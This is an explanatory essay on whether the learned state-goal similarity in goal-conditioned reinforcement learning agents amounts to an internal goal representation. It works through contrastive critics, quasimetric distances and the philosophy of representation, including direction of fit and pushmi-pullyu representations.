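# Whether a learned state-goal similarity counts as an internal goal representation

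## What is a learned state-goal similarity, and why would anyone call it a goal?

A learned state-goal similarity is a number that a trained agent computes from two vectors. One vector encodes the agent's current situation and a possible action, and the other encodes a goal someone has given it. A higher number means that the action suits the goal better, as far as the agent has learned, and the agent uses these numbers to choose its actions. Researchers have built maze solvers and simulated robot arms this way, and some of these agents can reach places that were never goals during training.

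The agent may have an internal goal, or it may only have a similarity measure that leads to goal-like behaviour. The second vector is naturally described as the agent's goal, but film recommenders use much the same arithmetic, and hardly anyone thinks they have goals. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to identify a machine's objectives from its internals, or to change them there.

### States, actions, values and goals

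The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a class of methods for training a system (the agent) to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent is in a state, written s, which could be a position in a maze or the joint angles of a robot arm. It takes an action, a, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that the task's designer has set to be high when things go well. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

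The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a reason to hurry. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on. The value of an action in a state, usually written Q(s,a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action first. An agent with accurate Q-values can choose well without looking ahead, because those values already include the expected future rewards.

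A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so the agent cannot compare them all. In such cases, designers train two networks, a critic that estimates Q(s,a) and an actor that learns to output actions the critic scores highly.

In this basic set-up the reward fixes one task. A goal-conditioned agent is more flexible because its policy takes a goal g as input alongside the state, and the reward depends on g. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, treat a goal as a yes-or-no test on states. The test can be strict (the world is in exactly this state) or loose (the puck is close to this point, wherever the arm is). The goal that the agent receives as input is called the commanded goal, even if the agent is poorly trained and heads somewhere else.

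### Two networks and a dot product

An agent can handle many goals by learning a separate value function for each, as an architecture called Horde did in 2011. But the agent then can't apply what it learns about one goal to a similar one. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced these separate functions with a single function, V(s,g), that covers all states and goals.

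Schaul and colleagues mostly used a design with two networks. One turns a state into a list of n numbers, φ(s), and the other turns a goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). Each list is a learned vector, called an embedding. A simple fixed operation then combines the two embeddings. This is usually the dot product (or inner product), which multiplies each entry in one vector by the matching entry in the other and adds up the results. In one experiment they instead raised γ to the power of the distance between the two vectors, so the value is 1 when the vectors coincide and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart.

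They trained the networks in two stages. First, they put the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and found a short vector for each row and column so that the dot product of the two approximated the entry where they cross. This is matrix factorisation, and it treats the states and goals only as labels. Second, they used regression to train one network to produce the row vector from a description of the state (a grid of pixels, in some experiments) and the other to produce the column vector from a description of the goal. On a small two-room maze, this was about ten times faster than training both networks directly on the values. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) uses the same two steps for agents that choose among whole skills as well as single actions, which adds dimensions to the table.

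A goal's vector therefore starts out as a summary of a column, containing whatever helps to reproduce how good each state is for reaching that goal. In a maze with four rooms, Schaul and colleagues tried vectors of only three numbers and could partly interpret them. One number seemed to separate the corners from the inside, and the other two together seemed to encode the room. Longer vectors kept making the predicted values more accurate, but fairly short ones were enough for the agent to act as well as it could, evidently because choosing the right action takes less information than knowing exactly how good it is.

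The individual entries of the vectors are arbitrary, however. Take any invertible matrix A, multiply every state vector by A and every goal vector by the inverse transpose of A, and all the dot products stay the same:

(Aφ)·(A⁻ᵀψ) = φᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀψ = φᵀψ

So two agents can compute all the same values and make all the same choices, yet have very different vectors for the same goal. ψ(g) is meaningful only in combination with the φ it was trained with.

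What made the design attractive was that it generalised. In one test the networks saw half of the states of a small maze as goals, and they then gave useful values for the other half. A harder test trained them on goals in three rooms of the four-room maze and asked for goals in the fourth. There the agent scored 24%, give or take 8, on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and perfect behaviour 100. That is poor navigation, but it is well above chance, and no goal in that room had ever appeared in training. (The agent had been in the fourth room, and the networks shared features between states and goals, so some of what it knew about the room as a place carried over to the room as a destination.)

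### Learning from goals reached by accident

Usually nobody has the values for the table in advance, and an agent that earns a reward only on reaching its goal may never reach it. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which the state is a row of n bits and each action flips one bit. The agent gets −1 at every step until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, and an agent that flips bits more or less at random receives only −1.

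Their remedy is hindsight relabelling. Suppose a hockey player shoots and the puck passes to the right of the net. The shot failed, but it would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it. When the agent tries for a goal g and ends up in some other state, the training procedure stores the episode as it happened. It then stores a second copy in which g is replaced by the state the agent reached and the rewards are recalculated, so the agent succeeds in that copy. This is legitimate because the goal affects only what the agent does, not how the environment responds, so the recorded effects of its actions are accurate under any goal. A standard algorithm solved the bit problem up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

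Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained without rewards. Their method takes a state and action from the agent's past, a later state from the same run, and a state picked at random from the data. It trains the networks so that φ(s,a)·ψ(later state) is high and φ(s,a)·ψ(random state) is low. To reach a goal g, the agent picks the action whose embedding φ(s,a) is closest to the goal's embedding ψ(g), as measured by their dot product, which is the similarity score. Eysenbach and colleagues point out in a footnote that "critic" has two meanings: in this kind of representation learning, a critic measures how similar two things are, while in reinforcement learning it estimates future return. They prove that the two amount to the same thing in their method.

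An agent of this kind can therefore learn ψ(g) mostly from runs in which it was pursuing a different goal and passed through g on the way.

### Left or right

Suppose an agent stands at a fork, and its embeddings have two entries each. Training has produced φ(s,left) = (0.2, 0.9) and φ(s,right) = (0.8, 0.3). Someone commands a goal with embedding ψ(g) = (1, 0). The score for left is 0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2, the score for right is 0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.8, and the agent goes right. Now someone commands a different goal, with ψ(g) = (0, 1), while the fork, the networks and the two action embeddings stay the same. Left scores 0.9, right scores 0.3, and the agent goes left.

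Subtracting the left embedding from the right one gives (0.6, −0.6), so the agent goes right whenever the first entry of the goal embedding is larger than the second. A goal embedding of (5, 4) would send it right just as (1, 0) does, and (1, 1) would produce a tie. Someone who sees the agent turn right therefore learns very little about which goal vector it is using.

Many agents also choose their actions partly at random. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a recent agent of this design in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. When its actions are discrete, the agent picks each one with a probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. With scores of 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right, the agent goes right 99.8% of the time at τ = 0.1 and about 65% of the time at τ = 1.

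### Four things that go by the name of "goal"

At the fork, "the agent's goal" could mean the input, its embedding, the score, or how the whole agent tends to behave. People switch between these meanings, which causes some of the disagreement about such agents.

The input is the commanded goal as the agent receives it, such as a picture of the target or, in one experiment by Schaul and colleagues, the screen coordinates of a pellet in the game Ms. Pac-Man. An agent can receive this input without showing any goal-directed behaviour. A network with random weights, for example, accepts the same coordinates but does nothing sensible with them.

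The embedding, (1, 0) in the example, is what the trained network produces from the input. It is the best candidate for a goal inside the agent, but how much it contributes depends on the training. Schaul and colleagues note that if there is only one goal, the goal embedding becomes a constant multiplier and the state network carries all the information about value. That agent might reach its goal every time even though ψ(g) doesn't select anything.

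The score is the 0.8. It depends on the state, action and goal together, and it changes at every step while the goal stays the same. It makes more sense as a measure of the agent's prospects than as what the agent is after, though people talking casually soon go from saying "the agent maximises similarity" to saying "similarity is its goal".

Finally, the whole agent has a disposition: it tends to end up at g from many starting points, even after being knocked off course. This disposition depends on the actor and the temperature as well as the embeddings, as the two values of τ show. It can also exist without embeddings, since an agent following a lookup table of the correct turn at every junction would also end up at g.

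### Two readings

On one reading, which could be called the goal reading, the agent has a goal and tracks its progress towards it. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) starts from Elliot and Fryer's definition in psychology, that a goal is a mental representation of some future thing that the organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. It translates this into a goal embedding and a function that measures progress towards the goal. An agent with two networks seems to have both. Murphy describes the generic agent similarly, as computing its own rewards by comparing its state with its "internal goal", and gives as one possible reward the similarity between an embedding of an image and an embedding of a sentence. The goal reading easily explains why the agent turned the other way at the fork.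 Its goal had changed, and one can point to the vector that changed.

The similarity score fits only loosely, though. The progress function of Colas and colleagues is a reward function, so it concerns the current state, whereas the similarity score is trained to reflect where the agent is likely to end up. It is also a stretch to say that the agent is committed to the commanded goal, which usually stays fixed through an episode because the training program holds it fixed. Colas and colleagues reserve the word "autotelic" for agents that generate their own goals, but they say that agents given goals from outside represent goals as well.

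On the similarity reading, the score summarises which states have tended to lead to which, because the vectors were fitted to a table of values or to a record of which states followed which. Bastankhah and colleagues suggest that the similarity between a state's embedding and the goal's encodes the agent's beliefs about where the goal is. Even this sympathetic description can support the similarity reading, since believing that something is in a certain place falls short of aiming to go there. On this reading, "goal" is a term the observer applies to the system. The usual source for this idea is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise it as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that one can say only how well a description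 in terms of beliefs and desires fits what it does.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internals. They cite recordings in which mice encoded their progress through a task, and conclude that a mouse need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tested whether a classifier could tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. The experiment seems weak evidence about the agents at issue here, since those small networks had no goal input, whereas a goal-conditioned agent receives its goal at a known input.

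Their worry about how finely one can specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow, and we can't tell which from its running. Inspecting ψ(g) doesn't settle it either. In the two-stage training, the target for a goal's vector comes from a column of values. If all the cheese in the maze is yellow and nothing else is, "cheese" and "something yellow" have the same column, and so the same target.

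## What does the similarity score measure?

The similarity score compares how likely the agent is to be at the goal later if it takes a given action now with how often the goal appears in its experience overall. Eysenbach and colleagues proved this for agents that learn by distinguishing states they actually reached later from randomly chosen ones.

### From a reward to time spent at the goal

The proof starts with a reward, although the method never computes one. For a goal g, the reward for taking action a in state s is

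r_g(s,a) = (1 − γ) · p(next state = g | s,a)

An action therefore gets a higher reward if it is more likely to put the agent in g on the next step. (When states are continuous, as joint angles are, p is a probability density.) With this reward, the designer doesn't have to decide how to measure closeness to the goal.

The Q-value adds up these rewards with the usual discounting:

Q_g(s,a) = (1 − γ) · [P₁ + γP₂ + γ²P₃ + …]

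P_k is the probability that the agent is in g exactly k steps after taking a in s. The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over future times. Q_g(s,a) is the probability that the agent is in g at a time drawn from that distribution. This probability is called the discounted occupancy of g. When γ is 0.99, the drawn time is 100 steps ahead on average, but nearer times are always more likely than later ones.

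Occupancy depends on both whether the agent reaches the goal and how long it stays there. An agent that arrives after 10 steps and stays has an occupancy of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. If it passes through the goal at step 10 and never returns, the occupancy is only 0.009. A state that the agent can always reach but never stay in will therefore have a low score. The score is often described as a measure of how reachable the goal is, which is close enough for most purposes.

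### Telling real futures from random ones

Contrastive training pairs a state and action with either a state the agent later reached (a positive pair) or a random state (a negative pair). Eysenbach and colleagues sample the delay before the later state from the distribution over future times that defines the occupancy. The critic classifies one pair at a time, estimating the probability that it is positive as 1/(1 + e^(−f)), where f is the similarity score φ(s,a)·ψ(g).

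Suppose the training data contain equally many positive and negative pairs, and consider all the pairs with a particular s, a and g. The positive ones occur in proportion to p(g|s,a), the occupancy of g after that action. The negative ones occur in proportion to p(g), the frequency of g among future states generally. So the best possible critic would judge such a pair real with probability

p(g|s,a) / [p(g|s,a) + p(g)]

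Setting this equal to 1/(1 + e^(−f)) and solving for f gives the optimal score:

f*(s,a,g) = log[p(g|s,a) / p(g)]

Since p(g|s,a) is the Q-value from the previous step, the optimal score is log Q_g(s,a) minus log p(g).

Suppose the goal's usual occupancy, p(g), is 0.10, and its occupancy is 0.20 after action a and 0.05 after action b. The score for a is log(0.20/0.10) = log 2 ≈ 0.69, since the agent is at the goal twice as often as usual. The score for b is log(0.05/0.10) ≈ −0.69, since the agent is there half as often as usual. The scores differ by log 4 ≈ 1.39.

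If the goal were ten times rarer in the data, with p(g) = 0.01, the scores would be 3.00 and 1.61. They would still differ by log 4, because p(g) is the same for both actions and cancels in the subtraction. The agent would therefore still choose a. An agent that samples actions in proportion to exp(score), at temperature 1, chooses a with probability 0.8 whatever p(g) is.

But p(g) does not cancel when comparing scores for different goals. Suppose a remote corner of a maze makes up 0.0001 of the data. If an action raises its occupancy to 0.001, the score is log 10 = 2.30. This is far above the 0.69 in the first example, although the agent is 200 times less likely to be in the corner than at g. A high score means that the action makes the goal more likely than its overall frequency in the data, not that the goal is likely or easier to reach than one with a lower score.

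### What the proof assumes

The formula describes a critic that performs its classification task as well as possible. The real critic is trained on finite data, and its vectors have a fixed length (64 entries in most of the experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues). A short vector limits which scores are possible. With one entry per vector, the score is a product of two numbers, so if a scores higher than b for one goal with a positive entry, it must score higher for every goal with a positive entry and lower for every goal with a negative one. Mazes with more than a couple of corridors don't follow this pattern. Longer vectors loosen the restriction, but the proof assumes that they are long enough.

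The critic also pools data that the agent gathered while pursuing many different commanded goals, so it estimates the average occupancy across the data-gathering policies. Suppose that after turning right, the agent has an occupancy of 0.60 at g when g is the commanded goal and 0.10 when the commanded goal is something else. If a quarter of the runs that turned right there were aiming for g, the critic learns the pooled occupancy, which is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.225. This average may be quite different from the agent's occupancy when it is trying to reach g.

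Many later agents use a multiple-choice version of the training task, in which the critic sees a state and action and has to pick the real future out of a batch. This version has a flaw that Eysenbach and colleagues work out in an appendix. Adding the same amount to all the scores for one state and action doesn't alter which future comes out on top, so the training leaves that amount open. The optimal score becomes

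log[p(g|s,a) / (p(g)·c(s,a))]

where c(s,a) can be anything. Say that c happens to be 8 for action a and 1 for action b in the worked example. The scores are then −1.39 and −0.69, and the agent picks the worse action. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps c close to 1. Another remedy is to turn the task round, so that the critic sees a future and has to pick the state and action that led to it. The open amount then belongs to the goal, where it is the same for every action and does no harm.

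*ViSA* (Nakamura, Yamanokuchi et al., 2026) argues that trained critics estimate values accurately only for goals the agent visits often, because places that take several steps or special conditions to reach rarely appear in the data. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha et al., 2026) compares distances between goal embeddings with the true shortest-path lengths in a U-shaped maze. The rank correlation was only 0.47 for a standard contrastive agent (1 would mean the same order throughout) and 0.76 for the paper's own variant, which tells the actor the direction and distance to the goal in embedding space. Even so, the two agents had almost the same success rate in that maze, about 85% averaged over training.

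That experiment is somewhat indirect evidence about the score because it compared ψ(s) with ψ(g), while the proof concerns φ(s,a) and ψ(g). Still, it suggests that an agent can navigate fairly well with a rough estimate of distance.

### Scores built as distances

Swaminathan and colleagues, like many others now, use the negative distance between the two vectors, −‖φ(s,a) − ψ(g)‖, as the score instead of a dot product, so the agent picks the action whose embedding is nearest to the goal's. In a simple environment, there is good reason to read this distance as a number of steps.

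Suppose nothing happens by chance and the agent can stay at the goal once it arrives. If it needs H steps to get there, its occupancy, counting the present moment as step 0, is γ^H. Taking the logarithm to base γ recovers H. With γ at 0.99, an occupancy of 0.86 means 15 steps. In the worked example, occupancies of 0.20 for action a and 0.05 for action b would mean that a brings the agent to the goal about 138 steps sooner. When H is the fewest steps in which any policy could reach the goal, it is the temporal distance from the state to the goal.

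This correspondence fails when outcomes depend on chance. For example, a shortcut might take 10 steps but work only half the time, and otherwise leave the agent stuck for good, while the safe route always takes 100 steps. The shortcut has an occupancy of 0.45 and the safe route 0.37, so the shortcut scores higher, yet its expected time to the goal is infinite. Whether the shortcut is "closer" depends on the definition of distance, and the score uses a particular definition, set by γ.

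Ordinary distance is also symmetric, but travel often isn't. An agent might drop off a ledge in one step and need 40 steps to walk back up, yet a symmetric distance is the same for both trips. *TLDR* (Bae, Park and Lee, 2024) trains a symmetric distance by spreading states as far apart as possible while trying to keep consecutive states at most 1 apart. If that limit holds at the ledge, the top and bottom are at most 1 apart, so an agent at the bottom would treat the top as one step away. Even so, the TLDR agent reached a wider range of goals in two simulated mazes than the two earlier methods in the comparison, perhaps because a robot walking around a maze can usually turn back.

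The remedy is to drop the requirement of symmetry. A quasimetric is a function d that is never negative, is zero from any state to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality:

d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z)

A quasimetric is an ordinary distance except that d(x,y) and d(y,x) may differ. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) covers agents that receive a penalty for each move until they reach the goal. It proves that the lowest possible total penalty for getting from one state to another is always a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric is the lowest total penalty in some environment. The triangle inequality holds because a route from x to z through y is one of the possible routes from x to z, so the best route can't have a higher total penalty.

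This argument only works for the best routes. An agent could be good at getting from the hall to the kitchen and from the kitchen to the garden, but hopeless when sent from the hall to the garden. Its actual travel times would then violate the triangle inequality. So designers who build a quasimetric into the critic assume that the critic should describe what is possible in the environment, whereas the contrastive score describes what the agent has tended to do. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also distinguishes the optimal distance from the distance that contrastive learning recovers, which reflects the behaviour in the data.

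Wang and colleagues compare their training method to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop when the shortest chain is taut, so the gap between them equals its length. The method pushes all states apart, but doesn't let the distance across any observed move exceed the penalty for that move. By the triangle inequality, the distance from s to g then can't exceed the total penalty along any observed path between them, so pushing the states apart makes it equal the smallest such total. The guarantee requires a deterministic environment, data that cover it well, and a network flexible enough to represent the true distances.

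One test used MountainCar, a standard problem in which a car must reach the top of a hill and gravity makes travel much harder in one direction than the other. Dividing the car's positions and speeds into a 160 by 160 grid made it possible to compute the true distances. Each method learned from data from a car driven at random. Only the quasimetric method recovered the true distances accurately. A symmetric distance trained with the same objective did not, and the contrastive critic's estimates were inaccurate even for the random driver's own travel.

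The contrastive score can also be turned into a quasimetric with a small correction, as Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, show. Its negative fails to be one as it stands because the distance from a state to itself isn't zero. Myers and colleagues subtract that leftover distance, which for a fixed policy gives

d(s,g) = log[p(g | start at g) / p(g | start at s)]

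and they take the smallest value over all policies. They prove that the result obeys the triangle inequality even when chance is involved. Their version with actions works similarly. If an agent that starts at the goal has an occupancy of 0.50 there, action a in the worked example is at a distance of log(0.50/0.20) = 0.92 and action b at log(0.50/0.05) = 2.30. The gap is log 4 again, so the agent's choice hasn't changed. But p(g) has gone, and zero now has a sensible meaning, which is being at the goal already.

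### A goal as a list of distances

In the two-stage training of Schaul and colleagues, a goal's vector summarised a column of values. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, make the column itself the definition of the goal. They represent g by the temporal distance to it from every state:

g ↦ [d*(s₁,g), d*(s₂,g), …, d*(s_K,g)]

In a corridor with four cells, A, B, C and D, the agent can move one cell at a time in either direction. The representation of C is (2, 1, 0, 1), and the representation of D is (3, 2, 1, 0). If a one-way door stops the agent from going back from D to C, the representation of C becomes (2, 1, 0, ∞). The representation of D stays the same because it contains only distances to the goal, not from it.

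Park and colleagues prove that a policy given only the current state and this list can reach every goal as well as the best policy that sees the goal itself. In the corridor, an agent at A with the list for C compares the entry for A, 2, with the entry for B, 1, and moves to B. Where chance is involved, the policy can average over the states an action might lead to. The list doesn't include where each action leads, so the policy has to encode that information.

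They also prove that the list leaves out irrelevant detail. Two camera images of the same arm position, one with a flickering screen in the background, are equally far from any given state, so they have the same list. This assumes that no image could have come from two different arm positions. The list also stays the same however the designer encodes the states, because it depends only on how long it takes to get from one state to another.

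A robot arm has too many states for such a list, so Park and colleagues approximate it. They train a value function that is the dot product of a state embedding and a goal embedding, then give the goal embedding to the policy. A dot product can approximate any continuous function of state and goal if the embeddings have enough dimensions. This value function is trained to estimate the shortest possible distances, whereas the contrastive critic reflects distances under past behaviour.

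This result partly supports the goal reading, because it shows that a vector built only from distances can completely specify a destination, at least for the purpose of reaching it. But it also supports the similarity reading, since everything in the list is a fact about travel times, and D has such a list whether or not anyone wants the agent to go there.

### The critic favours no goal

The critic can also score any goal it can encode, including places where nobody has ever sent the agent. These scores don't indicate which place the agent should go to.

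The occupancies after any action add up to 1, so an action can only make one state more likely by making others less likely. In the worked example, action a gives g an occupancy of 0.20 and all the other states a combined 0.80, while action b gives g 0.05 and the others 0.95. Someone who wants the agent at g should choose a, and someone who wants it anywhere else should choose b, even if they use the same critic and agree on all its values.

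Picking the goal with the highest score does not show which goal the agent favours. The score divides by p(g), so it is biased towards rare places, like the remote corner that scored 2.30. Ranking the goals by occupancy instead would pick out wherever the agent is most likely to be anyway. The agent uses neither ranking to choose its actions.

A preference arises when someone supplies a goal and the actor maximises the score for it. In the code that Eysenbach and colleagues published, the actor's loss, which training minimises, is the score multiplied by −1.0. Deleting the minus sign while keeping the critic fixed would make the actor learn to avoid whatever goal it received. The actor would still have the same information about how to reach that goal, and every similarity would be unchanged.

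Bae and colleagues use the same learned distance to reward two policies, and it suits both equally well. One policy earns a reward for getting closer to a goal. The other, which explores, earns a reward for getting further away from the states the agent has already visited.

The critic's training data can bias its estimates, but that bias doesn't by itself mean the agent wants to reach a particular goal. If an agent spent most of its training going to the kitchen, its critic will be more accurate about the kitchen than the cellar, and the occupancies it predicts will lean towards the kitchen. This can lead to bad choices when someone commands the cellar, but the actor would still look for the action with the highest cellar score.

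The network that produces ψ(g) encodes a state the same way whether or not it is a goal. During training, the same state can appear as a real future in one pair, as a random future in another, and as the goal when the critic scores the actor's attempts to reach it. With the network's weights fixed, the vector is identical in all three uses. This counts against the claim that ψ(g) is where the agent's goal is stored. A defender of the goal reading can make that claim while accepting all the points above, because it attributes the goal to the agent rather than to the critic alone.

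## What must an internal state do to represent a goal?

To represent a place as a goal, an internal state must both represent the place and guide the system towards it. On one recent account, it must also be able to guide the system there through different actions in different circumstances.

Machine-learning researchers use "representation" for almost any activity between a network's input and its output, so calling ψ(g) a "goal representation" does little to establish that it represents a goal. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for states that help explain why a system succeeds or fails at something. Their conditions work well for maps and beliefs, but goals require further conditions.

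### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three widely accepted conditions from this literature and turned them into tests for language models. She divides a network into an upstream part, which turns each input into a vector, and a downstream part, which turns the vector into an output. The vectors represent a property of the inputs if they meet these criteria:

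- Information: the vectors carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a vector could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

In one of Harding's examples, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This assumes that some state in the model normally carries information about parts of speech, that later layers use that information, and that the state was wrong in this case. Harding regards her criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

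The information criterion is easy to meet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose an agent receives one of two goals with equal probability. If X is the goal, the uncertainty about it, H(X), is one bit. If the agent's network gives the two goals different embeddings, anyone who sees the embedding Y can work out the goal. The remaining uncertainty, H(X|Y), is then zero, so the embedding carries the full bit. Embeddings from a network with random weights would also carry the full bit, as long as they differed between the two goals.

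In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels at which scientists talk about representation. At Level 1, the least restrictive, a state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or have a format that the rest of the system could use. Researchers often check the format by testing whether a simple linear formula can extract the information. At Level 3, the state must affect what the system does. Baker and colleagues don't think one level is more correct than another, since researchers have different purposes. But someone who asks whether an agent has a goal usually wants to know why it behaves as it does, and for that purpose Level 3 matters most.

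Yetman's conditions on information and use are close to Harding's, but he rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should help to explain failure, just as representation helps to explain success. Yetman replies that an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get a driver lost if the driver always holds it the wrong way round, and that a map that is wrong about everything except the highways works well for someone who only uses highways. Whether a system succeeds therefore depends on how it uses a representation, not only on whether the representation is accurate.

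These cases break the link between accuracy and success, but they do less damage to the criterion itself. It only requires that error be possible, and the highway map is full of errors. Without some possibility of error, it would also be hard to say what a state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. These correlations are consistent with the state representing dogs and sometimes being wrong, but also with it representing "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and always being right.

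A common response is to look at the state's function, meaning what it did in the past that explains why the system still has it. Landau and Keren point out that on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, learning can give a state a function, so an artificial agent doesn't need an evolutionary history. This is promising for trained agents because their designers know how the training was done. But it doesn't help with the earlier puzzle about cheese and yellow things, because training on yellow cheese fits both goals equally well.

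### A map doesn't aim at the station

A city map meets all of these conditions for representing the railway station. It carries information about where the station is, travellers use it to get there, and it could be wrong. But the map doesn't represent the station as a goal, and it is equally useful to someone who wants to avoid the station. Yetman says in a footnote that his conditions apply only to states that are supposed to fit the world, like beliefs, and not to states that the world is supposed to fit, like desires.

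Philosophers call this difference the direction of fit. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. When the list doesn't match the bag, the mistake is in the list if it is an inventory, but in what the shopper bought if it is a shopping list. Both lists can contain the same words, so nobody can tell which kind a list is from its words alone.

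Millikan calls a representation directive if its function is to guide the system that uses it to bring about what it represents. Desires are directive even though most of them may never be fulfilled. A representation is descriptive if the system's way of relying on it works properly only if what it represents is true. For example, someone who believes there is an umbrella in the closet and goes to fetch it will stay dry only if the umbrella is there.

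*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* distinguishes the producer of a representation from the consumer that uses it. The producer must make a description match the world, whereas the consumer must make the world match a directive.

In a contrastive agent, the goal encoder produces ψ(g). Training shaped this encoder to help distinguish real futures from random ones, which is a descriptive job. If ψ(g) has a directive role, that role comes from whatever uses the vector to choose actions, just as an inventory becomes a shopping list when someone uses it to replace what has run out. Studying the encoder alone is therefore not enough to find the directive role.

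The direction of fit also changes how the earlier criteria apply. If an agent only ever receives one goal, there is no uncertainty about its goal, so H(X) is zero and nothing inside the agent can carry information about it. Taken literally, the information criterion would therefore rule out goal representations in such agents. The criterion for error changes too, because a goal representation is wrong when it specifies the wrong goal, not when the goal goes unmet. If someone asks for milk and the shopper writes "mint", the shopping list is wrong, but a correct list doesn't become wrong because the shop has run out of milk.

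### Describing and directing at once

Some representations may have both directions of fit. Millikan named them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. For example, when a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call describes the situation, because it only does its job if there is food there, and it also directs the chicks to come and eat. Millikan assumes that the call leads directly to the action, without the chicks first combining a belief about the food with a desire to eat and inferring that they should go. Millikan considers such representations more primitive than separate beliefs and desires, which are useful only to an animal that can combine them.

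The similarity score looks like a good candidate because it both describes how much more likely an action makes the goal and influences whether the agent takes that action. As with the hen's call, what it describes differs from what it directs. Adding 5 to the scores of both actions in the earlier worked example would leave the agent's choices unchanged. But as a description, the new score of 5.69 for action a would mean that the action makes the goal about 297 times as likely as usual, which is impossible because the goal's usual probability is 0.10.

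How the agent uses the score also matters. Millikan says that if a bee marks nectar on an inner map and only ever uses the mark to fly to the nectar, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation. A score that an agent uses only to choose actions would also qualify. The learned distance in Bae and colleagues' agent serves two policies with different aims, so it is more like an ordinary map, which people can use for different purposes.

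Someone can also replace ψ(g) in a two-network agent and leave φ(s,a) unchanged, whereas the hen's chicks can't keep the information in her call and swap the goal of eating for another one. The agent computes the score through something like a very small practical inference, combining what an action tends to lead to with where the agent is supposed to go. So the score resembles a pushmi-pullyu representation at the moment of choice, but the agent has already separated its goal from its information about actions. This makes ψ(g) a better candidate for the goal representation than the score.

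The pushmi-pullyu category may also be too broad to help much. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu and the standard theory of functions is right, then all representations are pushmi-pullyu. In that case, calling the score pushmi-pullyu wouldn't distinguish it from a belief or a desire.

### The same outcome by different means

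A state can guide behaviour without representing anything. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls such states triggers. For example, when a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, it causes a muscle to contract. That causal explanation is enough, and saying that the cell represents the command to contract adds nothing to it.

Ward thinks a directive state is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different behaviours. One of her examples is a state in the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in planning movements, that leads a monkey to grasp an object. The state leads to a grasp even if the monkey uses different fingers or starts with its hand in a different position. Similarly, someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Mentioning the intention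 is useful because it explains what these actions have in common.

The state must also make a specific contribution, so that small changes to it lead to small changes in the outcome. Parts of the brain that maintain balance help a person throw a ball, but they also help with many other actions, so they don't represent throwing. This condition is useful for neural networks, where nearly every weight affects nearly every action.

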